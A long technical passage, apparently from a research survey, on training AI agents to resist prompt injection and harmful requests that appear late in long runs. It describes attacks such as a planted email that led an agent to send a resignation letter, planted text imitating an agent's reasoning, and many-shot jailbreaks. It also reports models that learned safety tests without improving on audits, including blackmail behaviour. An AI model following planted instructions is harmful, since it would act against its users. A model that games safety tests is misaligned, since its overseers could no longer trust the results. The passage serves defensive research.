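Search can take a very large amount of computation. The most direct method uses the model's gradients to choose a planted instruction token by token, testing many possible replacements at each step. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) estimate in *LOCALALIGN* that building this into training would take 31,928 GPU-hours, whereas ordinary fine-tuning took 2.5 hours on two GPUs, or 5 GPU-hours. They describe the difference as more than four orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 6,400. Chen and colleagues' search with language models took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus paid calls to commercial models.

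LocalAlign replaces the search with a guess about where the model is weak. Suppose a user asks whether a forecast is sunny and the correct answer is "True". Earlier training data might plant an arithmetic question whose answer, "98", is easy to tell from a proper one. LocalAlign instead uses one model call per example to write a question about the same forecast whose answer is "False". It first gives the model being trained some ordinary training against planted instructions, then trains it on the new examples, with more weight on those where the wrong answer is nearly as probable as the right one.

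For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a planted note that gets it to match a payment to the wrong invoice, instead of a request for the whole ledger. That action would look almost the same as ordinary work.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Qasper contains questions about long documents, and HotpotQA contains questions that take several passages to answer.

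| Training | InjecAgent | Qasper | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-SecAlign* | 13.5 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| LocalAlign without the nearby wrong answers | 21.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| LocalAlign without the extra weights | 1.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Full LocalAlign | 0.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The guess works well in these tests, but the evidence for the reasoning behind it is weaker. Gong and colleagues argue that models are more likely to produce wrong answers that are close to the right one. In their data, the correlation between a wrong answer's distance from the right one and its probability was −0.22, so distance explains only about 5% of the variation. The training also lowered Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 80.3% to 73.9%, though most of that drop also occurred with *Meta-SecAlign*.

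Unlike a search, this method never checks whether the current model fails on an example, so it can't reveal that the invoice agent is careful with invoices but careless with notes it saved 40 steps earlier. A developer might use it to make a first training set cheaply, then use search to find the remaining failures.

### Iterative hardening at OpenAI

OpenAI has run the loop on a far larger scale, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent. The attacker tried each draft attack in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions before settling on a final version. OpenAI then retrained the agent, prioritizing the attacks it was failing to resist.

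In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead. Some attacks led to harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. Those steps come after the hazard, though, which can be on the first page the agent reads. OpenAI published no success rates for this retraining.

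OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a later and stronger attacker, with about as much compute as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues converted existing training tasks into attack scenarios. Their software picks an insertion point, usually a tool call, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to delete a directory. The attacker can edit one tool result or a few unprotected files, and it tests drafts on the agent under attack. Once the attacker submits a valid attack, the software inserts it and resumes the agent from that point. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the agent earns one for resisting and completing its original task.

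This is much like forking a long run at a hazard, except that the agent and its tools are live. But the attacker controls only the hazard's content, because the software already determines when the hazard appears. The published results don't separate attacks early in a run from late ones.

A controlled experiment on a smaller model supports training the attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of the model against three attackers: an ordinary prompted one, a prompted one that could test its drafts, and one trained alongside the model. Models trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up most resistant. These tests used chat prompts in which a message tries to override higher-priority instructions, so they don't show how large the benefit is for agents.

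OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, holding back the stronger half along with several datasets and every agentic coding task. GPT-5.6 resisted about 50% to 89% of attacks across these held-out sets. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked tool-using agents in scenarios from a public competition, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The held-out tests are harder because they include the attacks that had worked best on other models.

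An early version of GPT-Red also found a type of attack that was new to OpenAI, in which the planted text imitates the agent's own reasoning. A developer who placed only known kinds of hazard would not have included it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, though other changes between the two models may have contributed to the improvement.

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, reports that the training did not affect ordinary capabilities and that tests for over-refusal showed no problem. Training against a search therefore need not cause the loss of tool-calling accuracy seen in SafeRSI.

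### Narrowing onto the attacker's habits

A search finds only the failures that its attacker is good at producing. In early experiments with a single defending model, the attacker, GPT-Red, often settled on one narrow class of attack. Wallace and colleagues solved this by training it against many models with different strengths. In a test with nine of these models, attacks found against one often failed against the others, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

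The agent can also become narrow, resisting the attacks it was trained on better than others. Over two rounds, SafeRSI cut attack success by 61% on ManipulationArena, which uses SafeRSI's own attack method, but by only 24% on AgentLAB. Chen and colleagues' models did better, resisting search methods they hadn't met in training. The attacks that still worked often presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so checking only whether the user's task was completed would have missed them.

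If one model writes every attack, its style can also reveal where the attacks were spliced in, so that model should write some harmless passages too. A developer could also reserve part of each round for random placements, which would keep early hazards and rare channels in the training set even if the search stopped selecting them.

The search can exploit the judge as well as the agent. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model had to avoid Unicode symbols, and the attacker simply asked it to reply in Chinese. The grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Training on this "failure" would teach the model to refuse a reasonable request. Repeated attempts make such errors much more likely to enter the data. If a judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one false report in 240 attempts is

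$$1 - 0.99^{240} \approx 0.91.$$

A developer should therefore have a second judge check the failures that the search keeps, as well as a sample of its other results. Chen and colleagues used a similar check in their evaluation, counting an attack only if nine separate judgements agreed. They also checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found no mistakes from this rule, whereas a simple search for a telltale word raised 67 false alarms.

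### Forgetting and diminishing returns

If the search looks only at the newest agent and training uses only the newest failures, the agent can repeatedly fix one weakness while an earlier one returns. Wallace and colleagues checked for this on the attacker's side by testing its saved versions against earlier and later versions of the defending model. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, so the attacker had not lost its ability to beat the older ones. *CoER* (2026) also trains an attacker and a defender against each other, and it keeps a population of past models, presumably so that neither side adapts only to its latest opponent.

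The simplest protection is to save every failure, include some old ones in each new round, and test the agent on all of them. With saved forks, this takes little extra work. The developer also needs to repeat the tests of ordinary work after each round. In its second round, SafeRSI lost another 1.5 points of tool-calling accuracy, while the safety gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

As the agent improves, each new failure takes more attempts to find. If a random attempt makes the agent fail 1% of the time, 240 independent attempts will find at least one failure in 91% of tasks. If that rate falls to 0.1%, the same search finds a failure in only 21%. A guided search does better, but it also needs more attempts as the agent improves. In Chen and colleagues' *AgentDojo* tests, the average successful attack took 109 attempts against the original Qwen model and 227 against the trained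 one, and the cost rose from about $6 to $35.

OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct attacks still works on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model scores above 97% on several benchmarks of planted instructions. It still expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, because attackers will keep adapting. When a search finds almost no failures, the agent may be safe, or the attacker may have stopped finding new kinds of attack. The developer can tell which by trying a different attacker, or by moving the hazard to steps and channels that the search has barely covered.

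## Does the training improve refusal late in a trajectory?

Safety training makes agents refuse many more harmful requests at the start of a run, but there is little direct evidence about refusal late in one. The experiments on agents don't report refusal by how far into the run the request appears. The closest controlled experiments used chat models. In one, training on long examples made models somewhat safer on long inputs than training on short ones did. In another, training on long attacks removed nearly all of the weakness that grew with length.

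### The comparison that would answer the question

The simple experiment described earlier trains one copy of the invoice agent on harmful requests at step 1 and a second copy on the same requests at step 55. To make the comparison fair, a developer should also train the first copy on the invoice recordings, as separate examples with no hazard, so that the two training sets contain the same text in a different arrangement. The developer should train a third copy on the recordings alone.

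The developer then tests all three on new harmful requests at steps 1, 5, 20 and 55. If $r_k(d)$ is the share of requests at step $d$ that a copy trained at step $k$ refuses, late placement adds

$$\Delta(d) = r_{55}(d) - r_{1}(d).$$

A positive $\Delta(55)$ would favour late hazards, and a negative $\Delta(1)$ would show what they cost at the start of a run.

The third copy is there because refusal can change over the course of a trajectory even without safety training. In SODA, Llama-3.1-8B went from 6% safe to 58% safe over 20 ordinary tasks. If an agent refuses 80% of requests at step 55, much of that may be due to the ordinary work in the earlier steps.

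Testing at several depths shows whether training changed the level of risk or its growth. Take a kind of hazard that becomes harder to refuse as the run goes on, with these invented refusal rates:

| | Step 1 | Step 55 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 60 | 30 |
| Training that changes the level | 80 | 50 |
| Training that also removes the decline | 80 | 80 |

A test at step 1 can't tell the last two rows apart.

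The responses in the two training sets have to be the same, because small differences in their quality can matter more than depth. In the last stage of building their ethical-advice chats, Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The model trained on these chats misbehaved in about 1% of agent dilemmas, compared with 19% when that stage was left out. It is easy to use the same responses in both sets when the hazard is a harmful request, because the agent can refuse it without using the history. This isn't possible for a forgotten rule, because a rule and its violation can't both come at step 1, so that kind of hazard needs a separate experiment that varies the distance between the rule and the action.

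The copies also need to start from the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments with *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models were trained on documents about different values, then fine-tuned on the same data about cheese preferences. Each generalised to the values in its own documents. The effect of late hazards might likewise depend on what the agent learned before this training.

Comparing training on early hazards with training on late hazards takes more than one run of each, because refusal rates can vary widely between identical runs. Researchers testing MOSAIC, the training method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with identical settings, and its refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. With one run of each kind of training, chance alone could then produce a difference of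 about 20 points. Six runs of each would reduce that to about 10 points.

The test should also continue after the agent refuses. Asif and colleagues found that some agents in *BLINDSPOT* respected a policy at first and broke it later in the same run. This was rare in the strongest models but much more common in weaker ones. A scorer that stopped at the first refusal would count those runs as safe.

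*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a matched comparison of this kind for a different question. OpenAI trained two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One version learned to refuse, and the other learned to give as much safe help as possible. OpenAI also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways, and saw similar patterns. A developer could use the same matched design to vary hazard depth instead.

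### The same questions with and without long contexts

The closest published experiment on training length is in *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which built about 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each has a long context, a question and a safe response. Some examples pair harmless documents with a harmful question, while in others part or all of the context is harmful.

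They also made a short version with the same questions and responses but no long context. They trained two models on each version for the same number of steps, mixing in an equal amount of LongAlign, a set of ordinary long-document tasks. For comparison, they did the same with HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, two standard sets of short safety examples. The "long" columns below give the percentage of safe choices on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with long contexts. The "short" columns give scores on SALAD-Bench, a set of short prompts strengthened with attack techniques.

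| Safety data | Llama-3.1-8B, long | Qwen2.5-7B, long | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Qwen2.5-7B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.2 | 51.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| *LongSafety* without the contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| *LongSafety* in full | 54.5 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

The short version produced a little over 60% of the improvement on long inputs in both models. The long contexts added 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen. Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data plus ordinary long data can't replace long safety data. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that choosing suitable questions and responses mattered more than length, and that length probably helped a bit.

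Even the extra 4 points may not come from length. Three of the eight training tasks have harmful text in the context, and one of these consists of dialogues in which an assistant misbehaves. Removing the context from those examples removes the hazard along with the length, so the full version showed the model many more attacks. This might explain the odd result in the last two columns, where the *long* examples improved safety on *short* prompts by about 20 points more than the short examples did.

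The differences are also close to the noise. With 1,000 questions, two equally safe models could differ by about 4 points by chance. Changing the training data can shift scores by about as much. Adding LongAlign to the full dataset raised Llama's score by 3.9 points and lowered Qwen's by 2.8.

Huang and colleagues trained models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, then tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. All six models trained on the full dataset still scored higher than before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 15 points at every limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, it shrank from 7.4 points at 32,000 to 3.4 at 64,000 and 1.4 at 128,000. The test questions average only 41,900 tokens, so raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 probably affected few of them, which would explain why most scores hardly changed.

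The models in this experiment chose among four written answers, without tools, a task in progress or a history of their own actions. The training improved their ability to recognise a safe answer to a question about a long document. This limits the experiment as evidence about refusal at step 55 more than the noise does.

Later work has added more measurements than training experiments. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), has 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe responses less than 55% of the time, and safety on short inputs didn't predict safety on long ones. *LongGuard* examines why guard models fail on long inputs, but its remedies involve no training.

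One small training result supports the opposite conclusion. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B according to a guard model's verdict on its responses. Training lowered the model's harmfulness score from 0.16 to 0.03, or to 0.05 when the training prompts also included long questions about Wikipedia articles. Both scores are low, and the model trained with the long questions was more helpful than the untrained model. The long questions were mostly harmless, so this tested adding length without adding hazards. The result suggests that the first copy in the decisive comparison, which sees long recordings and hazards separately, might not learn to combine them.

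Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, fine-tuned two chat models on safe multi-turn conversations with a research paper in context. The training cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 66% in Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 74% in Llama-3-8B. They did not test the same training without the papers, so the contribution of the long context is unknown.

### Level and growth in many-shot attacks

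*Many-shot jailbreaking* is an attack that fills the prompt with fake exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then makes a real request. The model is more likely to continue the pattern when the prompt contains more exchanges, or *shots*. Because the attack strengthens predictably with length, it is the best test of whether training changes the overall level of risk or how fast the risk grows with length.

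Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the relationship follows a power law. With $n$ shots,

$$-\log P(\text{harmful response}) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

A larger $C$ makes the harmful response less likely at every length, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly extra shots reduce that protection. $K$ is a constant that training hardly changed. If $K$ is zero, the number of shots needed to reach a given risk is proportional to $C^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, raising $C$ by 10% multiplies that number by 2.6. Raising $C$ only delays the failure, since an attacker with enough room in the context window can still add the extra shots. Lowering $\alpha$ to zero would stop the risk from growing with the number of shots.

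Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly to attacks of up to ten shots and tested them on attacks of up to 30. Supervised fine-tuning raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Instant did the same, even when many-shot attacks made up half of the training prompts, and so did general safety training. In terms of the invented table above, all of these methods changed the level but not the decline.

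Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks of 8 to 65 shots that end with a good response, ordinary conversations of up to 40 turns, and some number puzzles. For the attacks, they computed the loss only on the final response. They tested the model on 100 attacks at each length. The table gives the percentage of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate, before and after training.

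| Attack | 0 shots | 4 shots | 48 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 98 → 98 | 58 → 98 | 4 → 100 |
| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | 95 → 98 | 96 → 98 | 56 → 98 |
| Harmful questions, different source | 99 → 100 | 94 → 100 | 71 → 99 |

With no shots, the untrained model was already nearly perfect, so a test at that length would have shown no benefit from the training. With 48 shots, the benefit was as large as 96 points. This is the clearest published example of safety training that helps mainly in long contexts, and the benefit carried over to questions from a source outside the training data.

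Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the different outcome to the variety of their attacks. Half imitate the markers that separate a user's text from the assistant's, and half use the real markers. They say that without the imitations, the trained model doesn't generalise beyond its training set. But the experiments also differ in depth. Anil and colleagues tested attacks up to three times as long as those they trained on, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained across the full range they tested. If depth explains the different outcome, that supports placing training hazards at the depths where the agent will meet them. The models differ too, and neither team trained the same model on short and long attacks separately, so the comparison is only suggestive.

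Training did not completely flatten the growth. For one of the harmful-question sets, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would start to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They couldn't test this estimate because their setup limited the context to 8,192 tokens. They expect training on longer attacks might solve this as well.

On the usual tests, the trained model refused fewer harmless prompts than before and did as well on general conversation. After long ordinary conversations, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the untrained model's response better 53% of the time and the trained model's better 22% of the time. Both models' responses were acceptable, but the training had changed the model's style deep in harmless histories, where agents do most of their work.

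In another variant, the loss also covered some of the fake assistant's harmful replies, and the growth with length flattened even more. Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned this version because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour too.

A many-shot prompt is a history full of bad examples, while the invoice agent's first 54 steps contain none. The result is therefore much more relevant to an agent whose user keeps pressing for harmful help, where each concession is an example for the next, than to an agent that gets its first harmful request after an hour of bookkeeping.

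### What training did for an acting agent

*AgentDoG 1.5* (May 2026) has some of the most detailed results from training an acting agent on trajectories with inserted risks. The project fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on its 28,705 filtered safety trajectories and 50,000 ordinary tool-use examples. It also trained one version on the ordinary examples alone and another with unfiltered safety data. The table gives percentages, and the harmless *AgentHarm* score measures how well the agent does similar but harmless tasks.

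| Training | AgentHarm refusals | AgentHarm harmless score | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 83.6 | 77.2 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary work only | 27.8 | 63.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| With unfiltered safety data | 62.5 | 86.5 | 38.5 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| With filtered safety data | 75.0 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
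| Reinforcement learning only | 59.1 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 7.3 |
| Filtered data, then reinforcement learning | 77.3 | 84.2 | 53.0 | 2.8 | 22.8 | 3.1 |

The rise in refusals from 28% to 75% is convincing evidence that the training improves refusal when the hazard comes at the start of a run. Ordinary training did not change the refusal rate, so the safety data caused the increase. The score on harmless tasks also stayed at 83%, so the agent did not merely become less capable or start refusing everything.

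The results for planted instructions are harder to interpret. On AgentDojo, ordinary training alone cut the attack success rate from 10.5% to 4.8%. It also cut task completion when there was no attack from 77% to 36%, a nearly identical proportional drop, so the agent had probably just become less able to complete any task, including the attackers'. Adding the filtered safety data lowered the attack success rate to 0.7% while task completion recovered slightly, so that further drop looks like real resistance.

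On AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, ordinary training lowered the completion rate from 49% to 25%, and the safety data lowered it further to 6%. Only 1% of attacks succeeded, but that is weak evidence of safety when the agent completes so few tasks. The agent may have learned to ignore the legitimate instructions in AgentDyn's tool results, so the drop caused by the safety data could be due to the kind of task rather than its length.

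*AgentDoG 1.5* concludes that filtering preserves function-calling ability, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the original on BFCL (81% against 76%). But the losses on AgentDojo and AgentDyn did not show up on BFCL, so a developer who relied on it would have thought that the training had not hurt performance.

On Agent-SafetyBench, a broader test of unsafe behaviour, the share of safe runs rose from 34% to 53% after the full training. The version trained on ordinary work alone reached 49%, so the safety data accounts for only 4 of the 19 points.

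The project then used reinforcement learning on 15,222 simulated tasks. It put three versions of each scenario in the same batch or nearby ones: a clean task, one with a planted instruction, and one with a malicious user. This recovered some of the task completion lost in fine-tuning, raising AgentDyn completion from 6% to 23%, but it also reversed some of the security gains. On Agent Security Bench, which combines several kinds of attack, the attack success rate had fallen from 90% to 24% after fine-tuning, then rose to 47% after reinforcement learning. Refusals on *AgentHarm* rose by two points, or about four tasks if the test had 176 tasks, as the percentages suggest. The project saved the model every 50 steps and reported the best version, which tends to inflate the reinforcement-learning results.

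None of these numbers measures a late hazard. *AgentHarm* opens with its harmful request, and the project doesn't break down any result by depth. The training examples were probably shallow too, since they came from the same engine as ATBench and the project cut them off at 16,384 tokens. The project's main comparison meets two of the conditions for a decisive experiment, a fixed starting model and a version without safety data. However, it only varies whether safety examples are included, not their depth.

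Other researchers could fill part of the gap easily because the project released its models and datasets. They could retrain the ordinary-work and safety versions and run both on SODA at all eight depths. If the 47-point difference in refusals shrank after 20 tasks, that would be evidence that shallow training doesn't generalize to late hazards. If the difference stayed the same, developers would have less reason to train on long prefixes. However, ordinary tasks alone make many models safer in SODA, so the difference could also shrink because both versions' refusal rates approach 100%.

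### Preference training with a refusal action

MOSAIC gives agents an optional written safety check and a refusal tool. For each training task, the agent makes four attempts. A judge model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each attempt earns one point per win and half a point per tie. These scores can distinguish attempts that would all get the same label if the judge only labelled each one "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The judge evaluates the whole trajectory, so it can penalise an unsafe action in the middle even if the final answer looks fine.

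*Learning When to Act or Refuse* trained four models on Agent-SafetyBench and tested them on other benchmarks. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Successful planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 40 → 33 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 43 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 28 → 39 |
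| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98 → 98 | 34 → 39 | 30 → 18 |

The effect depended on each model's baseline. Phi-4 became more useful but less safe. Qwen2.5-7B became safer, although its 13-point gain in refusals is smaller than the 19-point spread between identical training runs. In a version without the written safety check, Qwen2.5-7B refused 59% of harmful tasks, well below all six repeat runs, so the check itself seems to help.

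Qwen2.5-7B improved much less on ordinary tasks with long contexts than on other multi-turn tasks, which is the only hint about the effect of length. But these tasks test skill, and there is no matching measurement for refusals.

MOSAIC also shows that instructions and a refusal tool can raise refusal rates without any training. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks as plain tool-using agents, but refused 92% and 91% with the MOSAIC instructions and refusal tool. When comparing training on early and late hazards, the developer therefore needs to give every copy of the model the same instructions and the same way to refuse, or the results may reflect differences in setup instead of training.

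### Where long tests are missing

Even a developer who had trained the right copies would have few long tests to use. *AgentDoG2* lists the sizes of the main collections of safety trajectories. The last column converts tokens to steps of the invoice run.

| Collection | Trajectories | Tool calls | Tokens | Invoice steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 564 | 1.8 | 470 | less than 1 |
| ASSE-Safety | 1,476 | 1.5 | 470 | less than 1 |
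| ASSE-Security | 817 | 1.6 | 780 | less than 1 |
| ATBench500 | 500 | 3.5 | 1,520 | 1–2 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 3.0 | 3,950 | 4 |
| HINTBench | 596 | 6.9 | 4,780 | 5 |
| ATBench-Pro | 1,000 | 49.0 | 57,510 | 58 |

Only ATBench-Pro, the long benchmark built with the forking engine, reaches the depth of the invoice hazard. No collection in the table has an average length between 5,000 and 57,000 tokens, so we can't use them to find where in a run behaviour starts to change. The averages also measure whole trajectories, not the position of the hazard, which can be shallow even in a long trajectory.

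All seven collections test whether a model can judge a finished trajectory. An agent may recognise a bad action in someone else's record and still take that action itself. A developer could use ATBench-Pro to test acting agents by cutting each trajectory just after its hazard and asking the agent for its next action, which requires no live tools. With 250 hazards at each of four depths, the margin of error on each refusal rate would be about 6 percentage points, small enough to detect a large decline with depth. But the agent would be continuing another model's work, and might behave differently after 54 steps of its own.

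Trained agents have been tested on longer trajectories, but these tests don't isolate the effect of hazard depth in training. ReDiR still blocked most attacks when the history contained eight ordinary requests, and SafeRSI's test runs averaged about 24 turns. Neither project trained a second version on shallow hazards for comparison.

### When the test improves and the audit doesn't

A higher refusal rate at step 55 could also mean that the agent has only learned the test. Anthropic encountered this problem when it trained Claude on ethical dilemmas built to resemble its tests for agents. Misbehaviour fell on those tests but, according to Kutasov and colleagues, not on separate automated audits, in which another system looks for bad behaviour across many situations. They consider such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing many of them.

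Their example from a released model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas. In their experiments, the model trained on the ethical-advice chats scored best overall in the audit, ahead of the models trained on dilemmas resembling the test.

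Generating the training data and the tests with the same engine biases the comparison of early and late hazards. The copy trained on hazards at step 55 may do better at that step only because the test resembles its training examples in other ways. To reduce the bias, the developer could train on invoices and test on customer support or coding, with hazards from a different source.

Anthropic's result is also a reason to train a fourth copy, using a small set of excellent short examples that explain why an action is wrong. Such examples cost far less than 55,000-token trajectories, and training on them has already changed how Claude behaves in agent tasks. If the fourth copy refused as often at step 55 as the copy trained on hazards at that step, long trajectories would be hard to justify for teaching refusal, though an agent might still need them to learn to remember a rule from step 2.
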